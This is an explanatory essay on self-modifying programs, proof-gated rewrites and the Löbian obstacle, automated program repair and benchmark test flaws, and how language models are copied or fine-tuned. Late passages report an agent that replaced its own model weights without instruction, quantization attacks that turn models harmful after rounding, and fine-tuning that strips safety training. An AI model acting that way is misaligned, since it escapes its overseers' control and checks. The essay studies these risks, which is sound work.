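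The search proceeds in phases. Each proof-writing program has a probability P, which is higher for shorter programs, and in phase i the searcher runs it for up to 2^i × P steps. Suppose a program with probability 1/1,024 needs 1,000 steps to write the right proof. It first gets enough time in phase 20, when its limit is 1,024 steps. By the end of that phase, the search has taken up to about 2.1 million steps, roughly 2,000 times as many as the program needed. Schmidhuber describes the search as having the optimal order of complexity, a standard that ignores constant factors of this kind.

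Before it rewrites anything, the machine must prove a target theorem about a candidate rewriting program, called the switchprog. In simplified notation, with u for the expected value of the goal, the theorem is

u(run the switchprog at time t) > u(continue as before at time t).

Once it has the proof, the machine checks that time t has not yet passed, waits until t, and transfers control to the switchprog, which may replace any of the software, including the proof searcher.

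Some target theorems are easy to prove. The machine only has to show which expected value is higher, without calculating either. Schmidhuber's example is doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher, which is clearly worthwhile if making the change takes a negligible share of the machine's lifetime.

### What "globally optimal" covers

Schmidhuber proves that every such rewrite is globally optimal, meaning that running the switchprog now is better than waiting for the searcher to find an alternative. The value of waiting includes the gains from any better rewrite the searcher would find later, so the machine will not accept a small gain that would prevent a larger one.

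The new program may still be far from the best possible one, because the comparison covers only what this searcher would later find. The machine may also never find a rewrite. Schmidhuber acknowledges that some combinations of environment and goal make every target theorem unprovable. The machine then keeps its original problem solver permanently and spends part of its time on a search that cannot succeed.

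The optimality theorem assumes only that the axioms are consistent, meaning that they never lead to a contradiction, but its conclusion requires them to be true. If a reward axiom states that pressing a lever earns 3 points when it earns none, the axioms can still be consistent, and the machine may prove that it should abandon useful work and press the lever for as long as it runs. Zhang and colleagues make the same assumption when they show that a version of their self-modifying program makes the same rewrites as a Gödel machine and is therefore also optimal.

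Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore improvements whose benefit it cannot prove. He argues that people cannot do much either when no proof exists, and that results such as Rice's theorem concern infinitely many inputs, whereas a real machine encounters only finitely many events in its lifetime. The second point is fair, but the first overlooks testing. The Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled its benchmark score by testing changes to its code instead of proving them beneficial.

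### Löb's theorem

A rewritten Gödel machine may still contain a proof searcher, which will lead to further rewrites. The target theorem has to account for these rewrites because they affect the total reward. Schmidhuber presents this as a strength, because a single proof then covers all the later changes that follow from the first. But the machine has to prove something about changes that nobody has proposed yet. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 blocks the argument that these changes will be good because the successor, too, will act only on proofs.

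Let T be a formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic. Proofs are finite texts, and T can treat texts as numbers, so T can express the statement "T has a proof of P", written □P. Löb's theorem is:

If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

So if T cannot prove P, it cannot prove "if T proves P, then P is true" either. The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency:

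1. Suppose T proves □P → P. Let T′ be T with the extra axiom "P is false".
2. T′ proves that T has no proof of P, because otherwise P would be true.
3. If T has no proof of P, then adding "P is false" to T causes no contradiction, so T′ is consistent. T′ can carry out this reasoning too.
4. T′ therefore proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, T′ must be inconsistent.
5. Since adding "P is false" to T leads to a contradiction, T proves P.

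### The Löbian obstacle

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied the theorem to self-modifying agents in 2013 and called the resulting difficulty the Löbian obstacle. They wanted an agent that could approve a successor of its own kind, which could then approve another, and so on. Researchers say such an agent "tiles" itself, as LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* explains.

Suppose agent A takes an action only if a formal system T proves that the action is safe. A is considering building agent B, which follows the same rule with the same T but thinks faster. A cannot predict everything B will do.

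1. To build B, A needs a proof in T that every action B takes will be safe.
2. A can prove from B's code that B takes an action b only if T proves "b is safe".
3. A must then get from "T proves that b is safe" to "b is safe", for every action b that B might take.
4. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this step only for actions that it can already prove safe directly.

A would have to examine B's possible actions one by one, and B's reliance on proofs would not help. A also cannot rule out the remaining actions by proving that T will never prove them safe. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so a proof that T does not prove some statement would also prove that T is consistent, and T cannot prove its own consistency.

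If the axioms of T are true, B's actions will still be as safe as A's. But A's own rule prevents it from building B.

### Ten levels of trust

One way around the obstacle is to give each successor a slightly weaker system. Let T₀ be arithmetic together with a description of the world. T₁ is T₀ plus axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true. T₂ adds the same kind of axioms about T₁, and so on up to T₁₀.

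An agent that uses T₁₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉, because the additional axioms of T₁₀ supply the third step of the argument. That successor can approve one that uses T₈, and so on. The tenth rewrite produces an agent that uses T₀. There is no theory below T₀, so this agent cannot approve another successor in this way. Each rewrite also leaves the agent able to prove less. For example, T₁₀ can prove that T₉ is consistent, but T₉ cannot prove its own consistency.

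Starting with a million levels allows a million rewrites. An agent can also start at an infinite level, with a system that combines the axioms of all the finite levels. It can then approve a successor at any finite level, such as level one billion, but the level it chooses limits the number of later rewrites. Mathematicians have defined much higher infinite levels, but any descending sequence of levels ends after finitely many steps.

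### What other responses cost

Yudkowsky's procrastination paradox shows what can go wrong when each agent in an endless sequence trusts the next one completely. An agent has to press a button at some point, but it may delay if it can prove that the button will still be pressed. It reasons that its successor will either press the button or delay only after proving that someone will press it later. Because the agent trusts such proofs completely, it concludes that the button will be pressed in either case, and it delays. Every successor reasons in the same way, so none of them ever presses the button.

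A proposal called parametric polymorphism allows an endless chain by limiting what each agent concludes. The system has a symbol κ for an unspecified whole number, and a rule that if κ is above 0 and the system proves some statement about κ, the statement is true of κ − 1. An agent acts only if it can prove the action will cause no harm for the next κ steps.

Suppose such an agent considers using one harmless step to build a successor with the same rule. The successor will act only if it has proved that no harm will follow for κ steps. By the rule about κ, the agent can conclude that no harm will follow for κ − 1 steps, and adding the building step makes κ harmless steps in total. If κ is 0, there are no steps to check. The agent can therefore approve a successor exactly like itself, and that successor can approve another in the same way.

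According to a comment on *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, an agent can always tile and never discovers anything about κ, so no later agent will find that κ has run out. But the agent cannot prove that κ is at least 1,000, so it cannot use its trust in later successors to prove that they will finish a task within 1,000 steps. The method therefore suits a goal of avoiding harm better than a goal of getting something done.

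Other researchers have replaced proof with probability. *Gödel, Löb, and the formal limits of self-referential AI* reviews two of these approaches. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues showed that an agent could assign accurate probabilities to statements about its own probabilities, with an arbitrarily small error, but no program can compute the assignment they describe. Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, is a computable method whose probabilities for mathematical statements become accurate over time. It is too slow for practical use, and its long-run accuracy does not guarantee an accurate probability for the particular rewrite an agent is considering.

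Stuart Armstrong observed that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he did not show that such agents tile. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) notes his observation and sketches tiling results for agents that maximize expected value.

One of their assumptions requires the agent to know which future choices will be best. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes this assumption. If the agent's error about those choices is at most ε, then no self-modification looks more than ε better to it than staying as it is. The error still has to shrink towards zero as the agent learns, or the agent may always have some incentive to change itself in ways its present version would not want.

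### Verifying the successor's code directly

The Löbian obstacle arises when an agent judges its successor by how the successor reasons. A gate can instead check the successor's code against a fixed specification. For example, accepting a new sorting program requires a proof that it sorts every list, but not a proof that everything T proves is true.

If the gate and its axioms never change, every version meets the specification as long as the axioms are true, no matter how many rewrites came before it. T cannot prove that its own axioms are true, but the operator who vouches for the program can have other reasons to believe them, as mathematicians do with arithmetic. The specification should require every version to submit its own changes to the same gate, unless something outside the program enforces this.

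CakeML, a verified compiler for a dialect of the programming language ML, has carried out a step of this kind on itself. A compiler translates source code into machine code. CakeML's developers used the proof-checking program HOL4 to prove that the machine code it produces behaves as the source program should, except that it may stop early if it runs out of memory. They also ran the compiler on its own source code inside HOL4, which produced a machine-code version of the compiler and a theorem that this version is correct.

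Löb's theorem is not an obstacle here, because the developers used HOL4 to prove a statement about one particular program and did not need it to prove its own reliability. They still have to trust HOL4's small core, their definitions of the source language and the processor, and the computer that runs the result.

The theorem covers the machine code itself, which matters for a program that reproduces. In 1984 Ken Thompson described a compiler with a hidden flaw that it inserted into every new copy of itself. Reading the compiler's source code would not have revealed the flaw. A correct proof about the machine code would rule out such a flaw.

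Direct verification takes a lot of work, because a developer who adds a feature to the compiler also has to extend the proof. It also requires an exact specification. Compiler writers can define a correct translation, but nobody has a comparable definition of a good answer from a general-purpose assistant.

### Can a program protect a rule in its own code?

If the gate that checks changes is part of the program, a change may alter the gate. Zhang and colleagues claim that a self-improving program of the kind they study cannot securely protect any safety rule in its own source code. They argue that some sequence of self-modifications overwrites the rule, and that self-modification can also remove the evaluator meant to veto such changes, because the evaluator's code is in the same source. They conclude that only a boundary the program cannot write to, such as separate hardware, can preserve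 the rule unconditionally.

The claim rests on their Theorem A1, which states that some finite sequence of modifications leads from any program of this kind to any text. Each such program stores an evaluator V and a modifier M. It simulates its own code for a limited time and passes a record of the run to V. M then takes V's output and the program's text, and produces the successor. Their definition requires every step to use the V and M stored in the current program. V and M always halt and give the same output for the same input, so a given program has exactly one possible sequence of successors.

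The proof does not follow that sequence, because it uses procedures that the given program may never acquire. It first replaces V with an evaluator that accepts everything, and M with a modifier that works through all possible contents of one part of the program. It then replaces M with a modifier that always outputs the target text. This last substitution alone would be enough to prove the result, since any program whose modifier always outputs a certain text becomes that text in one step.

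Theorem A1 is therefore false under its own definitions. If M returns the program's text unchanged, the program produces exact copies of itself forever. A program can also keep changing without losing its safety rule. Suppose M edits only a table of data and never changes M, V or the safety rule. The first version contains the rule, so every later version does too.

The theorem also conflicts with another result in the same paper. Zhang and colleagues prove that when their program uses a proof gate, every rewrite it makes is optimal. But if the program could reach any text, it could also turn itself into one that halts immediately and earns nothing, which would not be optimal.

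A rule's safety depends on what M and V do and on nothing else writing to the memory that holds the rule, because being part of the source does not protect it. If M can replace itself, someone must show that the replacement also respects the rule. Zhang and colleagues describe how a program could replace even the part of itself that is running. It first stores the new code as data, then makes the next version start from the new code, and finally overwrites the old code. An external gate offers protection against unnoticed flaws in M, but that protection is also conditional, because the gate runs on hardware that can fail and that some people can change.

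### Who verifies the verifier?

An external gate may need its own checker, and that checker may need one too. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that this regress never ends for AGI, by which he means a system that can run any computation and modify itself without restriction.

An update rule turns each program into a successor. Gumbau Mezquita proves that, for certain update rules, no program that always halts can decide whether the update will preserve any given program's status as safe or unsafe. This is Rice's theorem applied to the property "the update preserves safety". He concludes that an algorithm can certify a system's lasting safety only if the system eventually stops changing what it computes.

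A question that is undecidable over all programs may be easy to answer for one of them, so that conclusion does not follow. Suppose a program counts as safe if it outputs an even number on input 0. Let the update rule turn a program that outputs 0 on that input into one that outputs 1, and otherwise make the new program output 2 more than the old one. This rule meets the conditions of the theorem. No total program can decide for every program whether the update preserves its safety status, because that would require deciding whether a program ever outputs 0. But a program that outputs 2 will output 4, 6, 8 and so on after successive updates, so it is easy to prove that it stays safe even though it never stops changing.

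Gumbau Mezquita then considers a tower in which each AI system supervises the one below. He argues that a supervisor weaker than the system it checks can observe only part of that system's behaviour, so the system could change its output on an unobserved input without being detected. A supervisor strong enough to avoid this would also be a self-modifying AGI and would need its own supervisor. A finite tower therefore has an uncertified system at the top, and an infinite one has no certified level. He applies this dilemma to debate and other proposals for using AI systems to oversee each other.

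The argument about weak supervisors applies to testers, which judge a program by its outputs on particular inputs. A proof checker instead reads the code and a proof. It can establish that a doubling program always gives an even result without running the program. The checker can therefore be much simpler than the system it checks, and it never has to modify itself. But it rejects every change that comes without a proof.

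Gumbau Mezquita accepts that his results do not show that self-modifying systems are unsafe. He also accepts that exhaustive search can settle whether any single, fixed finite system is safe, though the search may take far too long. His example is chess, which has about 10⁴⁴ positions. But a small controller with 20 bits of memory has only about a million states, and a computer can check every state with every possible input.

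He also points out that a new version runs uncertified for a time if it starts before its check has finished. An operator can avoid this by keeping the old version in service until the check is done, though this slows updates.

The last checker still has to be verified. It is a small, fixed program, so people can inspect it and test it against independently written checkers. They have to step in again if the self-modifying program later needs stronger axioms, because the old gate cannot approve them by proving the new system reliable. Löb's theorem rules out such a proof when the new system includes the old one.

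## Repairing faulty code

A gate can compare a proposed improvement with the program already running, but a repairer needs something else to compare with because the program it starts from is wrong. The guarantee depends on whether the repairer has an intact copy, a full specification, a set of tests, or only the faulty program.

### What the repairer can compare with

This Python function should return the number of days in a month, ignoring leap years:

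```
def days(month):
    if month == 2:
        return 28
    if month in (4, 6, 9, 10):
        return 30
    return 31
```

Damage has changed one character. The list in the fourth line should end in 11 but ends in 10, so the function gives October 30 days and November 31.

A repairer with an intact copy of the original text can compare the two texts character by character and put the 11 back without knowing anything about calendars. This restores the original program exactly, including its mistakes, and removes every change the program has made to itself since it was copied. *Automatic Software Repair* (Monperrus, 2018) describes the same method for a program's working memory, where a system takes regular snapshots and returns to one after a failure.

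If the damage is slight, a repairer can use a fingerprint instead of the copy. A fingerprint is a short number, perhaps 32 bytes long, that a standard procedure computes from the original text. Changing one character of the damaged function gives about 11,000 possible texts, and the repairer can try each until one matches the fingerprint. Ten damaged characters would give far too many texts to try.

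A repairer with a full specification, here a table of the twelve correct outputs, can accept any program that computes the right function, because it can run each candidate on all twelve inputs. If there are infinitely many inputs, it needs a proof that the candidate is correct, and some correct repairs have no proof. An accepted repair meets the specification but may differ from the original in anything the specification leaves out, such as running time.

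Suppose instead that the repairer has only four tests, for January, February, April and October. Deleting the 10 from the list makes all four tests pass, but the program still gives November 31 days instead of 30. The guarantee covers only the four tested months.

A repairer with only the faulty program may not detect the fault, because the function runs without errors and returns a plausible number for every month. The repairer can still enforce general requirements, such as that a program must not crash. Monperrus describes programs that keep running after a request for an element beyond the end of a list by returning another element, which may be wrong. A language model might correct the month list without tests, because it learned about calendars in training. It is then using that knowledge as the specification, and the program's owner may have meant something else.

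### A repairer inside the damaged program

A self-reproducing program could try to use its self-description as the intact copy. It would rebuild its text from the description and compare the result with the file it is running from. A mismatch shows that either the description or the file is damaged, but not which one. If the fault is in the description, repairing from it will copy the fault into the working code.

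Damage may also hit the repair code. If the damage can change any character, it can turn the first instruction into one that stops the program before the repair code runs, so no program can recover by itself from every possible change to its own text. Something the damage can't reach has to start the repair and store whatever the repairer compares the code with. This trusted part can be small, such as a start-up routine in read-only memory that checks the program's fingerprint and loads a protected copy if the fingerprint is wrong.

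Two programs that each have both texts can also repair each other if only one is damaged and the intact one acts first. If the damaged one acts first, it may overwrite the intact one with faulty code.

Monperrus describes systems that respond to a failure by restarting the smallest component, then larger ones, and finally the whole machine. Here too, whatever does the restarting has to be outside the component that failed.

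### Locating, proposing and validating a patch

Automated program repair usually relies on tests because most software has no full specification. *Obstacles in Fully Automatic Program Repair* (Mousavi, Azizi Babani and Flammini, 2020) distinguishes repair, which changes a program's source code, from self-healing, which gets a failing program running again without changing its source code. A repair system locates the code to change, proposes a change (called a patch), and validates the result.

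To locate a fault, many systems compare the lines that run in failing tests with those that run in passing tests. In the calendar function, only the October test fails. The line `return 30` runs in that test and in one passing test, April, so it ranks as the most suspicious. The condition above it runs in the October test and in two passing tests, January and April, so it ranks second. The fault is in the condition, so a repairer has to try changing more than the top-ranked line.

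GenProg, an influential system from the University of Virginia, proposes patches that delete code, or that add or replace code using code from elsewhere in the same program. Monperrus reports studies in which many human repairs also only rearranged existing code. Other systems fill in templates for common repairs, such as checking that a value exists before the program uses it. A language model can write a patch directly.

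The system then validates each patch by running the tests. Changing `return 30` to `return 31` corrects October but breaks April, so the tests reject it. Deleting the 10 passes the tests, and so does replacing it with 11, but only the replacement is correct. Monperrus mentions a system that looks for the patch that changes the program's behaviour on the fewest inputs. This preference would select the wrong patch here, because deleting the 10 changes only October, whereas the correct patch changes both October and November.

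### Early evidence of overfitting

A patch overfits if it works on the tests but not on other inputs. GenProg's developers reported that it could fix 55 of 105 faults in large C programs in its largest evaluation. Monperrus writes that Qi and colleagues were the first to examine GenProg's patches thoroughly, and that they found most were incorrect. These patches had passed because the test suites were weak. Smith and colleagues then found that GenProg and related systems also overfit on programs written by students.

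Later systems tried to predict which of the patches that passed the tests were correct. Prophet, for example, learned from past human patches which kinds of change tend to be correct. It found correct repairs for 15 of 69 real faults from GenProg's benchmark. Mousavi and colleagues treat overfitting as the main obstacle to full automation, because a developer still has to check each patch.

### How reviewers judge language-model patches

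Language models write much better patches than GenProg did, but their developers still often use tests to judge the patches. SWE-bench Verified, the collection of 500 real Python faults used to evolve the Darwin Gödel Machine, counts a fault as solved when certain tests pass. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examined the passing patches of three language-model systems.

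The benchmark runs only the test files that the original human fix changed. When the researchers ran each project's complete test suite instead, 7.8% of the passing patches failed. They then had a language model write new tests that either the human patch or the machine's would pass, but not both. These tests showed that 29.6% of the passing patches behaved differently from the human ones.

Different behaviour can still be correct, because a fault report may allow several behaviours. Wang, Pradel and Liu inspected 77 of the differing patches by hand and judged 28.6% of them certainly incorrect. They estimate that about 11% of all passing patches were incorrect, which would have raised the systems' scores by about six percentage points.

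One example comes from SymPy, an algebra library. Creating a point with evaluation switched off caused an error about imaginary coordinates, even when the coordinates were ordinary numbers. The machine-generated patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation was off. The error disappeared and the tests passed, but the program now accepted points with imaginary coordinates. The human-written patch corrected the check itself.

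A patch can also be correct and still not be good enough to adopt. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports on 296 patches by five language models, nearly all of which had passed the tests. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects review the patches. Maintainers decide which changes enter a project's code. These four did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

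METR found that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the machine patches that passed the tests. This estimate adjusts for the maintainers' strictness, since they accepted only 68% of a set of human patches that the projects had already adopted. Their reasons for rejecting machine patches included poor style and damage to other code as well as failure to fix the fault, so the result does not mean that half the patches were wrong.

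The models also had only one attempt each, without the feedback a human contributor normally gets, and METR thinks better instructions could remove many of the problems. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, so the rejection rate may be lower for current models. METR found some sign that maintainers' approval was rising more slowly than test scores, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when the analysis included only models that were the best at their release.

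### Tests that reject correct repairs

Tests can also err in the opposite direction. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers independently reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the tasks.

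In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required details of the code that a correct patch did not need. For example, one test for pylint, a program that checks Python code, imports a function named `get_annotation`. That name is not in the task description, so a patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked features missing from the description. The description of one task included a single fault in a SymPy function, but the tests came from a human patch that fixed three.

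The 59.4% amounts to 82 tasks, so about 16% of the whole benchmark is flawed even if every task outside the audit is sound. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had earlier estimated that 5–10% of the tasks were flawed. The audit concentrated on tasks that a model often failed, where overly strict tests are most likely, so it provides little evidence of how often wrong patches pass the tests on easier tasks.

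METR's maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, for 27 tasks, and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one task. This does not necessarily contradict the audit, because the models in METR's sample may not have written the kind of correct patch that a test would reject.

OpenAI also found that every leading model it examined could reproduce the original human patch, or exact wording from the description, for some tasks. A model that has memorized the patch can use the right function name even when the description omits it, so passing a test that requires that name is partly a sign of memory.

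OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a collection of harder tasks. It withdrew that recommendation after a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher confirmed 200 of them, and human engineers identified 249 broken tasks, so OpenAI estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro is broken.

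This time the audit also looked for tests that check too little and so accept incomplete repairs. The engineers judged this the main fault in 9.4% of all the tasks, compared with 4.1% for the AI-assisted review. Leading models had scored as high as 80.3% on the public tasks. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, the top-scoring model must have passed at least roughly a third of the broken ones. It may have submitted incomplete repairs that the tests accepted, or guessed or remembered requirements missing from the description.

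### When a protected part contains the fault

A repairer with a perfect specification can still fail if it may not edit the right part of the program. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, proves this for small programs made of logic gates. With four inputs, one gate combines inputs 1 and 2, another combines inputs 3 and 4, and a top gate combines the two results. Each gate can be AND, which outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1, OR, which needs at least one 1, or XOR, which needs exactly one. The faulty program uses AND throughout, and the correct program computes

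(v₁ AND v₂) OR (v₃ AND v₄).

Changing the top gate to OR repairs the program. Now suppose the repairer may change only the two lower gates.

1. Take the input 1, 1, 0, 0. The correct output is 1, because v₁ and v₂ are both 1.
2. The gate for inputs 3 and 4 receives two 0s. AND, OR and XOR all turn two 0s into 0.
3. The top AND gate therefore receives a 0 and outputs 0, whatever the other lower gate does.

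The repairer cannot get the right answer with any choice of lower gates. The same argument works for any larger tree of this kind. If the first half of the inputs are 1 and the rest are 0, every gate in the second half outputs 0, so the top AND gate also outputs 0.

Lu notes that this proof no longer applies if the repairer may insert negations, which turn 0 into 1. But negations would not help in the four-input program. The correct output is 1 for both 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 1, 1. The top AND gate outputs 1 in both cases only if each lower part outputs 1 when its own two inputs are 0. The program then also outputs 1 for 0, 0, 0, 0, where the correct output is 0. The repairer would have to connect the parts to other inputs or bypass the top gate.

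In ordinary software, a repairer can often avoid a faulty function by no longer calling it. This is not possible if every output has to pass through the faulty part, as with a safety filter at the end of a program. A designer can protect the filter from bad changes by preventing the program from editing it, but the program may then be unable to correct a fault in the filter, so someone else has to be able to replace it.

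### Searching with counterexamples

When the repairer's search can reach the correct program, counterexamples can speed up the search without ever ruling that program out. A counterexample is an input on which a candidate fails, together with the correct output. In Lu's method, an exact verifier, which accepts a candidate if and only if it is correct, returns a counterexample for every candidate it rejects. The repairer keeps every counterexample and skips any later candidate that fails on one of them.

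For the calendar function, suppose the first candidate deletes the 10. The verifier returns a counterexample showing that November should have 30 days. The repairer can then skip every candidate that gives November 31 days. It can't skip a correct candidate, because a correct candidate gives the right output for every input, including those in the counterexamples. So it finds the same correct candidate as a repairer that submits every candidate in the same order, and it calls the verifier at most as many times.

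Lu tested this on programs with eight inputs and seven editable gates, which gives 3⁷ = 2,187 possible programs. Submitting every candidate took 1,094 verifier calls on average. With counterexamples, the average was 10.4, and no search took more than 35. The total work fell by less, because the repairer still had to test the skipped candidates against the stored counterexamples. Lu also used Lean, a proof-checking program, to check this result and the one about the uneditable gate.

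These experiments did not use a language model, and the verifier compared complete tables of outputs. A table for eight binary inputs has 256 rows, but one for 40 would have about a trillion. In practice, repair programs usually have to use tests instead, and a test can be wrong. If a test wrongly requires the answer 31 for the number of days in November, the filter discards every correct candidate. A test that requires a particular function name does less harm, because it discards only the correct repairs that use a different name.

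Some verifiers use random numbers and occasionally give the wrong verdict. Lu shows that if a verifier accepts each correct repair with probability at least 2/3 and each wrong one with probability at most 1/3, a majority vote over N independent runs is wrong with probability at most e^(−N/18), which is below 0.4% for 101 runs. Asking a language model for 101 verdicts on the same patch does not give this guarantee, because the model may make the same mistake every time.

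### Programs that correct their own answers

Running a faulty program three times and taking a vote also doesn't help if the program always gives the same wrong answer to the same input. In *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems*, Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld (1993) got around this for certain mathematical functions by running the program on other, randomly chosen inputs.

Let f(x) be the last three digits of 7x, for whole numbers x from 0 to 999. This function is linear, which means that f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y), if we keep only the last three digits of every sum. Suppose a program P computes f correctly except on 10 of the 1,000 inputs, and that one of its errors is P(5) = 0 instead of 35. To find f(5), choose a random number r, say 400, and calculate

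P(405) − P(400) = 835 − 800 = 35.

For any input x, the method uses P(x + r) − P(r). Since r is equally likely to be any of the 1,000 inputs, P(r) is wrong with probability 1%. The number x + r is also equally likely to be any input, so P(x + r) is wrong with probability 1% too. The probability that at least one of them is wrong is at most 2%. Now repeat the calculation with three independently chosen values of r and take the majority answer. As with three stored copies, at least two must be wrong for the vote to fail, which has probability of at most

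3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.0012,

or about 0.12%.

This holds for every x, including the inputs on which P always fails, because the probability comes from the choice of r. If P is wrong on less than a quarter of all inputs, more trials can make the error as small as needed. Above a quarter, a single trial may be wrong more than half the time, and a vote no longer helps. P's code stays faulty, and each answer takes six runs of P instead of one.

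The user also needs to know that P is right on most inputs. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) explains how to test this without a list of correct answers. One test picks random x and y and checks whether P(x + y) = P(x) + P(y). A program that computes 8x instead of 7x would pass, so a second test checks whether P(z + 1) = P(z) + 7 for random z. Together, the two rules give the value of f at 1 and each later value from the one before. They therefore determine f on every input, which is why a mostly correct program is enough.

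The correcting code must be trusted to choose random numbers, add, subtract and count votes correctly. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld also require it to differ from P by running faster than any correct program for f, not counting the time spent in P. It therefore cannot simply compute f again, perhaps with the same mistake that the programmer made in P.

The method works for functions that are random self-reducible, meaning that we can easily calculate f(x) from the values of f at random inputs. According to Warmbrand, they include:

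- remainders after division
- multiplication of whole numbers, with or without taking a remainder
- modular exponentiation, which raises a number to a power and takes the remainder
- multiplication of matrices and of polynomials over a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements

To multiply x by y, for instance, the corrector splits each number at random into two parts, uses P to multiply the parts, and adds the four products. If P is wrong on at most 1/16 of all inputs, all four products are right with probability at least 3/4. Polynomials over a large enough finite field can also be corrected, but one of degree d needs d + 1 values from P, so a single trial may be wrong up to d + 1 times as often as P.

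*Systematic Use of Random Self-Reducibility against Physical Attacks* (2024) applies such correctors to faults that an attacker causes. Experts used to derive the necessary relations by hand. *Learning Randomized Reductions* (2024) describes a method that runs a program on random values, searches the results for such a relation and formally verifies it. Many functions have no such relation. The calendar function has none because the lengths of the other eleven months do not determine the length of November.

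## What a trained network copies when it copies itself

A large language model consists of a short program that multiplies and adds numbers, and billions of weights, which are numbers set by training. Most of what the model can do depends on the weights, which nobody can read the way a programmer reads source code. People and AI agents still make successors to a model by copying its weight files, altering them, or training new models on its output, and what a successor inherits depends on the method.

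### The weights or the whole agent

A claim that an AI system has copied itself is unclear until someone specifies what belongs to the system. The system could be the weights alone, or it could be an agent, which combines the weights with an instruction prompt, tools such as a command line, and controlling code that passes text between the model and the tools.

*Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* (Collins, 2026) describes a test by the security lab Irregular in which an agent had to fix an app. The agent replaced the app's language model with a fine-tuned version, meaning one that had been trained further. The same model also ran the agent, so the agent changed its own weights without being told to switch models. The agent survived the change if it is defined as its controlling code and prompt, but a different program replaced it if it is defined as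 its weights. An operator who checked only the agent's source code could have missed the switch.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, by contrast, rewrote its Python code but not its language model, so a fingerprint of the weights would have been the same before and after.

### Copying the weight file

Weights are stored on disk as a string of bits, like any other file, and an ordinary copy command duplicates them exactly. A model with 27 billion weights, at two bytes per weight, takes up 54 gigabytes. Comparing the fingerprints of the original and the copy is enough to confirm that they match.

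The copied file needs software to load the weights and run the network, just as a Python quine needs a Python interpreter. Running the network usually also requires a powerful graphics chip.

Two machines with identical weights may produce different text. One reason is that language models usually choose each word partly at random. Another is that computers round the results of their arithmetic, so the order of the steps can change the result. In Python, `(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3` gives 0.6000000000000001, while `0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)` gives 0.6. Two chips that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore get slightly different sums. If two words are almost equally likely to come next, that difference may change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then differs too.

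### Rounding and fine-tuning

Operators often round the weights to save memory. At four bits per weight, the 54-gigabyte model shrinks to 13.5 gigabytes, but each weight can take only 16 values instead of 65,536.

The rounded model is a different program. Suppose a tiny network outputs "yes" if the sum of its weights is above zero and "no" otherwise. If the weights are 0.14, 0.14 and −0.26, the sum is 0.02 and the output is "yes". Rounded to one decimal place, the weights are 0.1, 0.1 and −0.3, so the sum is −0.1 and the output is "no".

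Rounding errors in a large network often cancel out, and benchmark scores may hardly change. But a benchmark covers few inputs, and an attacker can exploit the differences it misses. In *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024), Egashira and colleagues produced models that behaved well at full precision and harmfully after rounding. A safety test of the original therefore does not show that the rounded version is safe.

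Fine-tuning changes a model's weights to change its behaviour, and it can also change behaviour the developer wanted to keep. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) points out that fine-tuning can remove the safety training of any model whose weights are public.

### Training on a predecessor's output

A developer can also make a successor without access to the old weights by training a new network on text that the old one wrote. The new network learns only from the behaviour that appears in that text.

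Suppose a model uses a certain phrase in one text out of 1,000, and a developer trains the successor on 1,000 of its texts. The probability that the phrase appears in none of them is

0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.37.

If the successor never learns the phrase, its output will not contain it, so later generations cannot recover it. A phrase may also become more common by chance, but because losses are permanent, variety tends to fall over the generations.

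Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this effect, called model collapse, in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They fine-tuned a language model with 125 million weights on Wikipedia articles, then fine-tuned each new model on text generated by the previous one. Given a passage about medieval architecture, the ninth-generation model continued it with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in each generation, the models got only slightly worse.

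Zhang and colleagues regard collapse as a separate obstacle to self-improvement, one that would affect even a system with a perfect model of itself. Whether it occurs depends on what the developer does with the old data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues compared replacing the data in each generation with adding to it. They worked out both cases for linear regression, which fits a simple formula to noisy data:

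- If each generation's data replaces the previous data, the error after n generations is n times the error of the first.
- If each generation's data joins all the earlier data, the error is at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n² times the error of the first. This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

After ten generations, the error is ten times the original if new data replaces the old, and at most 1.55 times if the data accumulates. The researchers found the same pattern when they trained small language models on children's stories. The models got worse with each generation when the data was replaced, but not when it accumulated.

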